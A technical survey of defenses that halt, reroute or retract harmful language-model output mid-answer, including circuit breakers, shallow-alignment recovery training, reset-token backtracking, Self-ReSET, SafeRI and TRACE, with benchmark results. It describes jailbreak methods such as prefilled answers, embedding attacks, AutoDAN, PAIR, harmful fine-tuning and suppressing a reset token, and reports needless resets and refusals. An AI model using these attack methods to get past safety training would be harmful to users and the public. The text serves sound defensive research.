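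Here the model decides based on the whole exchange, and no classifier needs to flag the text in progress. Anthropic developed the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of AI models, so it isn't a good test of how much harm ending a conversation prevents. It probably prevents little, because although the user can't send further messages in the ended conversation, they can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing keeps innocent users from losing long conversations, but it also gives a persistent attacker another try.

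In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on repeated, needless cruelty towards its models. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company enforces the ban mainly by having Claude end the conversation. The ban took effect on November 12 and doesn't cover ordinary frustration or research on models. Claude's ability to end conversations now extends to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

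OpenAI can go further and end a customer's access. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning, then withdraws access to GPT-5 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It can also block one end user of an app, and says it currently cannot reverse such a block. Under the expected-loss rule, cutting off access needs far stronger evidence than a single alarm because it would do so much harm to an innocent person. Much weaker evidence is enough to end a conversation that the user can reopen with an edit.

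### Training harmful text to break down

All of these halts depend on software outside the model, or on the model's decision to stop. Representation rerouting instead changes the model so that it can't easily continue a harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, made the newer name, "circuit breakers", better known.

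Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so once an attacker gets past them, the model can still write the rest. Zou and colleagues aimed to disrupt the internal states, or representations, that the model uses to write harmful text. They wanted this to work regardless of which prompt had led the model to comply, just as a circuit breaker cuts the current regardless of what caused the overload.

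The training needs two data sets, one of which, the short circuit set, contains harmful text. Zou and colleagues used a model without safety restrictions to generate short harmful requests and answers. They removed examples that closely resembled questions in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses many harmful requests, so processing a request could activate its refusal instead of the states they wanted to change. They therefore added harmful answers without the requests.

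The other data set, the retain set, contains text that the model should process as before. It includes ordinary conversations and questions from XSTest, a collection for detecting excessive refusals. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals so that the training would not damage the model's existing ability to refuse.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Keep one copy of the model frozen. Attach small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to layers 0 to 20 of a second copy.
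2. Run both copies on the same harmful text and compare their activations at layers 10 and 20. Penalise the second copy if its activations still point in the same direction as the frozen copy's.
3. Run both copies on the same text from the retain set, and penalise the second copy for any difference.
4. Adjust the adapters to reduce the two penalties.

For a harmful text, let u be an activation in the frozen copy and v the matching activation in the trained copy. The first penalty, the rerouting loss, is:

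Lₛ = max(0, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

The term u · v is the sum of the products of the matching entries of u and v. ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of u and v, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

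For a text from the retain set, let a be the frozen copy's activation and b the trained copy's. The retention loss is the distance between them:

Lᵣ = ‖a − b‖

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two:

L = cₛLₛ + cᵣLᵣ

The weights cₛ and cᵣ change during training. Zou and colleagues explain that the rerouting weight starts high and falls while the retention weight rises, although the algorithm printed in the first version has the two formulas the wrong way round. In the order that matches their explanation, they are:

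cₛ = α(1 − t/2T) and cᵣ = αt/2T

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and α is a constant that scales the weights. For Llama-3, T was 150 and α was 10, so cₛ fell from 10 to 5 and cᵣ rose from 0 to 5.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the cosine term works. Suppose the frozen copy's activation on a harmful sentence is u = (3, 4), which has length 5.

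| Trained copy's activation v | Cosine with u | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0/25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −25/25 = −1 | 0 |

The loss reaches zero at a right angle, so turning the activation further doesn't lower it. Suppose that v is (5, 0) at step 75, and that an activation on harmless text has drifted from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. The weights at that step are 7.5 and 2.5, so the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. Training can reduce it by turning v further away from u or by moving the harmless activation back toward (1, 2).

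The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The finished model also needs no separate monitor while it runs.

### Why the output becomes nonsense

The rerouting loss penalises one direction without specifying a replacement. In the two-number example, only two directions are at right angles to u, but in a space with thousands of dimensions there is a vast range of them. The loss is the same for all of them, whether or not they correspond to anything the model could sensibly write.

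The layers above layer 20 have no adapters and were previously trained to turn familiar activations into sensible text. When they receive unfamiliar activations, the model must still pick a token, which is likely to fit poorly. The model's tendency to continue in the same direction may then keep it writing nonsense.

The cosine also doesn't depend on an activation's length, so (40, −30) would score the same as (4, −3). Zou and colleagues found that activations often became much longer after the breakdown, even though they had not trained the model to lengthen them.

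A figure in the first version showed the model outputting end-of-text tokens, which mark the end of an answer. This makes the method look like it halts the output cleanly, but nothing in the loss rewards the model for stopping.

The breakdown can begin before the model generates any text. In one test, Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening words of an illegal drug recipe as though it had already written them, and its activations changed sharply from layer 10 upwards while it was still processing those words. With a slightly altered opening, the rerouted version of another model, Mistral-7B, broke down only after it had started writing. Zou and colleagues say that under attack, the model commonly starts to comply, then produces nonsense before it reveals anything harmful. In the kitchen example, the sentence about the gas would begin normally and turn into nonsense before it reached the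 method.

### Robustness and false alarms

Zou and colleagues call rerouting "attack-agnostic" because, they argue, the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. If so, developers need only examples of harmful answers for training, and don't have to anticipate the countless ways an attacker could phrase a request.

Their results supported this. They did not train against any particular attack, and they tested with both ordinary harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced the harmful answer.

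| Test | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without an attack | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Attacker directly changes the numbers that represent the input | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

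The second row is the most relevant to harm detected mid-answer, because it shows what happens once a model has already started a harmful answer. In that test, ordinary safety training stopped very few attempts on Llama-3, while rerouting stopped nearly all of them.

The models lost little general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions out of 10, Llama-3 fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. A Mistral model trained instead to resist one specific kind of attack scored 6.00, and attacks on it still succeeded 31.7 percent of the time on average. In a separate test of harmful tool use, Zou and colleagues forced Llama-3 to begin its answer with a tool's name. Rerouting cut the share of harmful requests it complied with from 87 to 14 percent.

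The argument that this defense works regardless of the attack assumes that every route to a harmful answer passes through states that the training has changed. Zou and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this. When they trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its protection in other categories depended heavily on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. Developers therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harmful answer, even if they don't have to anticipate the prompts.

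The claim also didn't hold against stronger testing. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reported a 100 percent success rate against the published models, using an improved attack of a kind that Zou and colleagues had already tested. The attack requires direct access to the model's internals, which someone using a chatbot through a website doesn't have, and Zou and colleagues had called this kind of threat unrealistically strong. The result is still evidence that the harmful ability remained in the model, and it matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Zou and colleagues also limited their claim to single-turn conversations, which excludes attacks that build up over several turns.

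Rerouting also causes false alarms. Zou and colleagues tested 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted refusals and broken output, which they detected by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Rerouting raised the combined rate from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama-3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral. Both rates were still well below the 20.6 percent measured for Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024.

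The increase in spoiled ordinary requests looks worse when compared with current halting systems. For Llama-3, the increase was 4 percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 requests. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05 percent of traffic in Anthropic's shadow run, which is 80 times lower. The comparison is rough because the requests and models were different, but few companies would accept a method that spoils an extra 1 in 25 ordinary requests.

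The balance between safety and usefulness is also harder to adjust, because the developer would have to retrain the model. With a classifier, an operator can change the threshold without changing the model. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of Llama-3's retain set, the average attack success rate across six tests fell from 2.5 to 0.6 percent, but the MT-Bench score dropped from 8.0 to 7.7.

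### What software and users receive

A halt is easier for other software to handle than gibberish. It has a recognisable code, so an app can discard the text, explain what happened or try another model. A rerouted model provides no such code. If it eventually produces an end-of-text token, the software records a normal ending. Otherwise, it writes until it reaches the length limit, and the software records only that the answer was too long. The hardware shop's program could print the gibberish in either case, even if it checked for refusals correctly.

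A person would notice the gibberish but could easily mistake it for a technical fault. A householder who sees the safety advice turn into random words would likely press "try again" rather than reword the question. Each attempt uses more computation and may fail in the same way. The gibberish may also remain in the conversation and affect later answers, because the app receives no signal to remove the turn.

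Rerouting has two advantages over a halt. It acts within the model's computation, so it doesn't have to wait for a separate detector to classify a chunk of text. It is also built into the model's weights. A company that serves a model through its own API can run a classifier for every user, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the protection built into it, so gibberish may be the only response that works by default, at least until they alter the model.

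### Ending a breakdown with a clean stop

Zou and colleagues suggested steering harmful activations towards a meaningful target, such as the representation of the end-of-text token or a direction associated with refusal, but left this to future work. One possible loss is 1 − cos(v, e), where e is the chosen target direction. In the example above, if e were (4, −3), the loss would be zero only when v pointed in that direction, so (−4, 3) would no longer give zero loss.

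This may be difficult in practice. Zou and colleagues changed activations at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, so the later layers would have to preserve the signal and turn it into the right token. Their experiments with other targets were also discouraging. When they pushed Llama-3's activations towards a constant random direction, training failed to converge. Using a new random target at each step worked, but left an average attack success rate of 9.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the cosine loss. A direction that is meaningful to the model could do better than a random one, but these results don't show that it would.

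A simpler option is to let the model break down and have the surrounding system stop it. Zou and colleagues propose a probe that detects the change in the activations, ends the answer and tells the user that the request is considered harmful. The growth in the activations' length could help, since the system can measure it without running the original model. However, on one of their test prompts, the length grew sharply at layer 20 but not at layer 10. A system that can't read activations could check the text for high perplexity instead, though it would need to avoid cutting off unusual but legitimate text, such as a list of serial numbers.

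A model that learned to produce the end-of-text token at the right moment would stop without gibberish, but the API would normally report "end_turn", just as it does for a finished answer. The shop would again print a leaflet with three pairs of products instead of seven. To avoid this, the developer could train the model to produce a special token reserved for refusals, which the serving software could translate into the "refusal" stop reason.

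## Training the model to back up and refuse

A model that backtracks replaces the harmful text with something safe instead of leaving the answer unfinished. Few models do this reliably without special training, because ordinary safety training gives them almost no practice at recovering once they have started a harmful answer.

### Why a bad start is hard to recover from

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the original models. They gave each pair of models 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each token of the answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the KL divergence:

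D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the original model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The result was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower after that. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

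This shortcut is possible because the opening words strongly influence the rest of the answer. Before any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent.

The usual training methods don't correct the shortcut. People who write example answers refuse harmful requests from the first word, and they wouldn't naturally write half a bomb recipe before refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

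The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. In the extreme case, training reduces the first probability to 0, so the product is 0 even if the second probability is 1. Such a model would pass any test in which it starts its own answers, but would always complete the harmful answer if an attacker supplied the first token. Llama-2-7B-Chat was less extreme, but it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases after five tokens of a harmful answer and in 57 percent after 40 tokens.

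The weakness extends beyond the opening of the answer. Lyu and colleagues describe an attack that inserts text at a random point in the answer, causing the model to continue harmfully.

A refusal at the start doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned small code-writing models on harmful examples, as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service might. They then measured how likely one of these models was to open with a refusal for each of 110 harmful requests. The probability was above 90 percent for 32 of the requests, but in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then wrote harmful content.

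SAFEHOLD is a defense that adds two safety objectives to the customer's fine-tuning. One keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer close to those of the original model. The other trains the model on every token of a standard refusal. Both use the same eight harmful prompts. Without a defense, attacks on five models succeeded 95.08 percent of the time on average, and SAFEHOLD cut this to 23.05 percent. A version that kept the first objective but trained only the first token of the refusal left the rate at 61.68 percent. This is good evidence that the later tokens of a refusal need training too. We can infer little from these figures about how often an ordinary chatbot behaves this way, because somebody was trying to corrupt the models and the comparison used a single random seed.

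Another approach is to have the model assess the request before it answers, as in *ShallowDefend* (2026). The effect of safety training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades afterwards as the trained and untrained models' predictions converge. This design therefore probably helps little when an answer turns harmful several paragraphs later.

### Giving the model practice at recovering

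Qi and colleagues' own remedy was to train on the situation that ordinary data leaves out. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer after k tokens and trained the model to write the refusal next, by minimising:

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text looks odd, with the first step of a recipe breaking off into "I cannot fulfill your request". The researchers also trained the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests, so that those answers wouldn't change.

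After this training, when the model's answer began with 40 tokens of a harmful response, it went on to produce harmful content in 4.5 percent of cases, down from 57 percent. The model also became more resistant to attacks that the training examples didn't cover. On one benchmark, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply succeeded 19 percent of the time, down from 65.6 percent. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

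More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extended the effect of safety training further into the answer by training the model in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, this suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models. Those tokens still fall within roughly the first paragraph of a long answer.

Models may already have much of the information they need to recover. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signs of harm become easier to read as a harmful answer gets longer. But they are clear only when the system inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and are much less clear at the answer's own tokens.

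This training teaches the model to change course partway through an answer, but it doesn't remove what the model has already written. If the model stops after the first step of a harmful recipe and apologizes, the user can still read that step.

### A token that discards the answer

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, let the model take text back by adding a special reset token to its vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software serving the model discards everything before it and returns only what comes after. The model can still read the discarded text while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

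Training has two stages. For the first, the researchers needed fragments of harmful answers, so they cut each answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the fragment unsafe. This gave fragments that contained real evidence of harm but didn't run on for the whole answer. For a prompt x, an unsafe fragment u and a safe answer s, the loss is:

L = −log p(reset, s | x, u) − log p(s | x)

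The first term teaches the model to reset after the fragment and then write the safe answer. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. The fragment appears only to the right of the bar, as context. If the loss also covered the fragment, it would train the model to write harmful text and then delete it.

The second stage is preference training, which shows the model two answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Some pairs encourage resetting by ranking the start of a harmful answer, followed by a reset and a safe answer, above the complete harmful answer. Other pairs discourage resetting by ranking a safe answer above one that starts safely, resets and becomes harmful.

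In the pairs meant to discourage needless resets, the worse answer contains such a reset but also ends in harm, so the model can learn to reject it for the harm alone. A pair in which both answers end safely would isolate the needless reset. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but keep to the simpler design.

They tested Llama-3-8B on 1,033 harmful prompts:

| Training | Harmful answers | Prompts on which the model reset | MT-Bench score |
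|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, both stages | 5.2% | None (no reset token) | 6.68 |
| With resets, first stage only | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| With resets, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 6.1 percent, but its detailed results give 5.2 percent. The smaller Gemma-2-2B improved less, from 10.8 to 6.1 percent, and its MT-Bench score fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

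The first stage alone barely helped because the model hardly ever used the reset token when its own answer started badly. But when an attacker supplied a blatantly harmful start, this version of Llama reset 66.7 percent of the time. Preference training largely fixed the model's failure to catch its own bad starts.

The answer after a reset isn't always safe. AutoDAN, an attack that automatically rewrites long jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 37 percent of attempts against the fully trained Llama. The model reset on 84.5 percent of attempts, so at most 15.5 percent could have succeeded without a reset. On at least 21.5 percent, then, the model gave a harmful answer after resetting. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider can prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. The user then loses any help the new answer might have given.

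### Removing only the harmful part

Discarding the entire answer makes sense if the whole request was harmful, but it loses useful text when a long answer goes wrong in only one place. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of good code and then adds one offensive comment.

A BSAFE model first produces a marker that names the kind of violation. It then copies the harmful passage word for word, to identify what to replace, and writes a new version. In one training example, a description of a good leader changes from "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident", and the rest of the answer stays the same. Each policy has its own marker, so an operator can adjust each policy separately. For example, the operator of a medical research tool could turn off corrections of medical information and keep those for racism.

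The researchers tested this on 100 answers that began well and then turned harmful. An ordinary Gemma 2 9B produced harmful content in 52 percent of cases, a model with reset training in 45 percent, and the BSAFE model in 9 percent. The test was small, and the researchers built it themselves for this kind of failure. They also attribute the reset method they compared against to Qi and colleagues, whose training doesn't delete text, so the 45 percent may not reflect how well a reset token would do. On the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used, BSAFE cut the rate of harmful content from 61 to 5.7 percent, which is stronger evidence that the method works.

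Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* that copying out the harmful passage, as BSAFE requires, takes time, and that BSAFE's training data had made the model's ordinary answers worse. In a comparison judged by Google's Gemini 2.0, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2 percent of the time against one with standard training.

The new method replaces the copying with a short command that names the type of violation and then the number of tokens to remove. The researchers made training data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model itself, so the original answer shows where to cut and how to continue naturally. With this data, the win rate rose to 49.4 percent, which is nearly even.

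A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, and another language model, the critic, checks them for violations. The rewards are:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Removes a harmful passage and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Removes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
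| Leaves a harmful passage in place | −1 |

These numbers imply a threshold like the ones in the expected-loss rule. Suppose the probability that a passage is harmful is q, the rest of the answer is safe, and any correction would succeed. Removing the passage earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and leaving it earns (1 − q) − q. Removal is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Because the rewards are the same for every kind of harm, this threshold also applies to the most severe harms, for which it is far too high.

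An answer with no harmful text earns the same reward as one the model successfully corrects, so the reward discourages writing harmful text only because corrections can fail. This matters if the user sees any of that text before the correction.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, made a large difference on ordinary harmful requests. Across five Gemma and Llama models, attacks succeeded 24 to 28 percent of the time with standard training, 14 to 17 percent after the first stage, and 1 to 2 percent after both. When attackers planted harmful text in the middle of an answer, however, the first stage alone cut the success rate to between 3 and 6 percent, and reinforcement learning didn't improve on that. Zhang and colleagues' results with the reset token followed a similar pattern. Written examples teach a model to recover from planted text, but it seems to need feedback on whole answers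 to learn to correct harmful text it wrote itself.

When the researchers blocked the backtracking commands in the finished model, attack success rose from 1 to 18 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from actual corrections, and only a little from a general tendency to write safer text. Even with a critic that was right only 82 percent of the time, attack success on the same requests was just 2 to 4 percent. Training takes a lot of compute, about 800 GPU hours per model.

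### What each method keeps

In the kitchen-sink example, suppose the model has written 150 tokens of good advice about storage and ventilation, followed by 12 tokens of the sentence about producing gas.

| | Full reset | BSAFE | Removing a set number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens discarded | 162 | 12 | 12 |
| Extra tokens needed to make the correction | 1 | 14 (two markers and a copy of the passage) | 2 |
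| Storage and ventilation advice | Lost, unless the model writes it again | Kept | Kept |
| What comes next | A refusal or a new answer | A safe replacement | A safe continuation |

Writing the advice again would take 2.5 seconds at 60 tokens a second. A local correction is clearly better for the worried householder, because the model can go straight on to something useful, such as first aid.

The same correction could be a mistake for a different user. If someone had asked how to make the gas, the first 150 tokens might list the products and quantities in an innocent tone, and removing the last 12 tokens would leave most of the recipe. A local correction works when the harm is confined to one passage, but a full reset is safer when the whole answer serves a harmful purpose. The system also has to identify where the harm began, which is harder than detecting it.

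### Recovering during the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can turn harmful too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, a different group from the one behind the reset token, train models to recover at this stage. Earlier methods mostly used bad reasoning that had been prepared in advance, which may not resemble the mistakes a particular model makes. Self-ReSET collects each model's own mistakes as it trains:

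1. The model reasons about a prompt, and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token of the reasoning.
2. If two tokens in a row get a label other than "safe", the training software cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the fragment.
3. The model later restarts from that fragment. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, isn't a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0.
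4. The store holds 256 fragments. New ones replace the oldest, so the model practises on mistakes it has made recently.

Before training, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B responded safely to 56 percent of a set of disguised harmful requests. Reinforcement learning without the stored fragments raised this to 82.8 percent, and Self-ReSET raised it to 95.1 percent. The model still answered 96.4 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 98.8 percent, and its maths scores held up.

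The researchers also started models partway through their own unsafe reasoning, to see how deep the recovery went.

| Model | Safe after 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning | Safe after the full unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 87.7% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, after | 74.8% | 39.7% |

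Qwen3-8B recovered almost as well from a long stretch of bad reasoning as from a short one. The other model didn't, so the length can still matter even after training designed to help models recover.

Two models trained with Self-ReSET still gave safe answers only 23.5 and 37 percent of the time when attackers hid the harmful purpose inside reasonable-looking steps. The detector may be partly responsible, because a model gets little practice on the mistakes its detector misses. In a check of 2,935 fragments, 94.2 percent of the detector's alarms were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the unsafe fragments, 904 in all.

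The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model can work through a dangerous procedure in its reasoning, reject it, and still receive the full reward. That does little harm if the product hides the reasoning, but users who can see the reasoning can read the procedure there.

### Why the text has to wait

Backtracking can only take back text that the user hasn't seen. If the software holds back the latest B tokens and the model removes a larger number, X, the user has already seen X − B of them. With the 62-token buffer from the earlier example, the model can remove the 12 dangerous tokens before the user sees them. A full reset after 162 tokens would make 100 tokens of harmless advice vanish in front of the user, much as Copilot's definition did.

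If users are never to see text disappear, the software must hold back the entire answer to allow for a late full reset. Zhang and colleagues' software avoids this problem by removing the discarded text once the answer is complete. Local corrections suit streaming much better. The method that removes a set number of tokens needs only a small buffer, provided the model issues the command soon after the harmful passage begins.

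Deletion also depends on the software that runs the model. People who download an open-weight model run their own software, so they can print the discarded text instead of deleting it. They can also make the model less likely to produce the reset token. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted 20 from the token's raw score, the model gave about twice as many harmful answers. Representation rerouting doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use a reset token.

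Backtracking is convenient for developers who use a provider's API, because their app receives only the corrected answer. They don't have to clean up the conversation, as they would after a halt.

### What false resets cost

The fully trained Llama reset on about 515 of the 1,033 harmful prompts, although the model with ordinary training gave harmful answers to only about 54. The two models may start their answers differently, so the difference isn't an exact count of false alarms. But some resets were clearly unnecessary. When asked for a tutorial on spreading fake news, for example, the model declined, reset, and declined again at greater length.

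On these prompts, users waited an average of one second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced 12 percent fewer useful tokens per second. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's raw score removed most of this slowdown and kept the model about as safe. In ordinary conversations, resets were rare and had a negligible effect on speed.

A false reset delays an innocent user by only a second if the new answer is as helpful as the old one, but the user loses the answer if the model refuses instead. Refusal is a real risk, because the safe answers used to train resets came from conversations in which the alternative answer was harmful, and many of those safe answers are refusals. MT-Bench would hardly reveal this problem, since it tests skills such as writing and maths and the model almost never reset on it.

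A false local correction removes less text but can do more damage. Suppose the model writes that two products under the sink must never be mixed because they give off a toxic gas, then mistakes this warning for an instruction. It deletes the sentence and continues with advice about shelves and labels. The householder gets a fluent answer without its most important line and, unlike with a halt or a refusal, no sign that anything is wrong.

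## Redirecting to a safer answer or another model

A system can also keep the text it has already written and change what comes next. In the kitchen-sink example, the user keeps the advice about storage and ventilation, and the answer continues with a warning or first-aid advice instead of the sentence about producing gas. Developers can train a correction that switches on partway through an answer, edit the model's activations as it writes, or have another model write the rest.

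### A correction that switches on when needed

In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These weights stay off until an answer starts to become harmful, whereas ordinary safety training changes how a model answers everything, including harmless questions.

Each training example contains a request, the start of a harmful answer cut off just before the first clearly risky token, a short transition such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The rest of the harmful answer is not used in training.

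One component, the recogniser, is a probe on the model's final layer that estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. The other is a LoRA adapter on five middle layers. Representation rerouting uses the same kind of add-on. The adapter learns to write the transition and the safe continuation, and as in reset-token training, the risky opening serves only as context.

A counter connects the two. If rₜ is the recogniser's score at token t and τ is the threshold, the counter for the next token is:

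cₜ₊₁ = K if rₜ > τ, and otherwise max(cₜ − 1, 0)

The adapter is on while the counter is above zero. Ma and colleagues set τ to 0.8 and K to 8, so one alarm switches the adapter on for eight tokens, and another alarm in that time restarts the count. The score arrives after the model has computed its probabilities for the current token, so the correction starts with the next one. If the recogniser raises the alarm on time, this is much faster than the separate classifier in the earlier example, which could let 62 tokens through.

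Eight tokens, barely half a sentence, can be enough to redirect an answer. Once the answer contains "but that would be dangerous, so I should stop here", the original model will probably continue safely on its own.

The main results for Qwen3.5-9B, on scales where 100 is best, were:

| Version | Average of five safety tests | Average of three general tests | XSTest (includes needless refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
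| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 | 90.50 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 | 90.50 |
| Same adapter, always on | 89.41 | 60.44 | 81.33 |
| Preference training | 88.85 | 44.95 | 86.89 |

SafeRI achieved about four-fifths of the always-on adapter's safety gain and kept almost all of the model's general ability. This is good evidence for switching a correction on selectively. The gain is small, partly because the original model already handled most of the test requests safely. On three other models, the gain was between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

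The method is also sensitive to its settings. Keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of 8 eliminated the safety gain, and lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 made the model perform slightly worse than the original on a mix of five tests. Ma and colleagues chose both settings on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, so the gains on new questions may be smaller.

SafeRI did little against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The attack's success rate after ten attempts fell only from 25.31 to 24.06 percent. A correction can't help if the recogniser fails to predict the harm.

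The recogniser also fires on harmless text. In the safety tests, between 3.9 and 8 percent of first activations were false alarms. Those tests consist largely of dangerous requests, so the false share would be much higher in ordinary traffic. The recogniser does respond to the answer and not only to the question. When Ma and colleagues gave it safe and unsafe openings of answers to the same prompts, it caught 92 percent of the unsafe ones, and 88.5 percent of its alarms were correct.

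SafeRI is also slightly slower. On 20 harmful requests, it took an average of 8.9 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 for the original model, even though its answers were shorter.

SafeRI's most important limit, shared with Qi and colleagues' recovery training, is that it never removes text the model has already generated. Ma and colleagues describe the intervention as "causal but not retroactive". The quality of the training labels therefore matters a lot. If they mark the start of harm too early, the adapter interrupts harmless answers, and if they mark it too late, harmful text gets through. The start is often hard to label because no single token marks it.

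### Editing activations towards a safer concept

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's activation at every token instead of waiting for an alarm, and edits the activation if it resembles those from harmful answers.

First, they sorted activations from thousands of labelled answers into 800 recurring patterns, which they call concepts. Then they scored each concept by how often it turned up in harmful answers. Let N be the number of training answers that contain the concept, H the number of those that are harmful, and r the overall share of harmful answers. The smoothed harmful share is:

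p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

For a concept with p above r, the harmfulness score is:

s = (p − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose 40 percent of the training answers are harmful. A concept that appears in 90 answers, 78 of them harmful, has p = 82/100 = 0.82 and s = 0.42/0.6 = 0.7. A concept that appears in a single harmful answer has p = 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and s ≈ 0.09. Without the smoothing, that one answer would have made the concept look completely harmful.

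For each harmful concept, TRACE finds the harmless concept whose average activation is closest, and takes the direction from the first average to the second. When the model writes a token that matches the harmful concept, TRACE rotates the activation towards that direction by:

rotation = λ × (s / s_max) × θ

Here θ is the angle between the activation and the chosen direction, s_max is the highest score of any concept, and λ is an overall strength the developer sets. If λ is 0.5, θ is 90 degrees and s_max is 0.875, the first concept gets a rotation of 36 degrees and the second about 5. A concept with a score of zero or less gets no rotation. Rotating the activation doesn't change its length.

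Unlike representation rerouting, TRACE steers the model toward a concept it already uses in harmless text. One common edit on Qwen3-8B steered it from instructional guides for cyberattacks to refusing a request for information.

Garg and colleagues tested it on two sets of prompts, WildGuard and S-Eval. They measured harm on prompts that had originally produced harmful answers, and refusals on prompts that had produced safe ones.

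| Model and test set | Harmful answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 87.3% → 30.6% | 24.8% → 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 63.4% → 6.2% | 55.7% → 55.5% |
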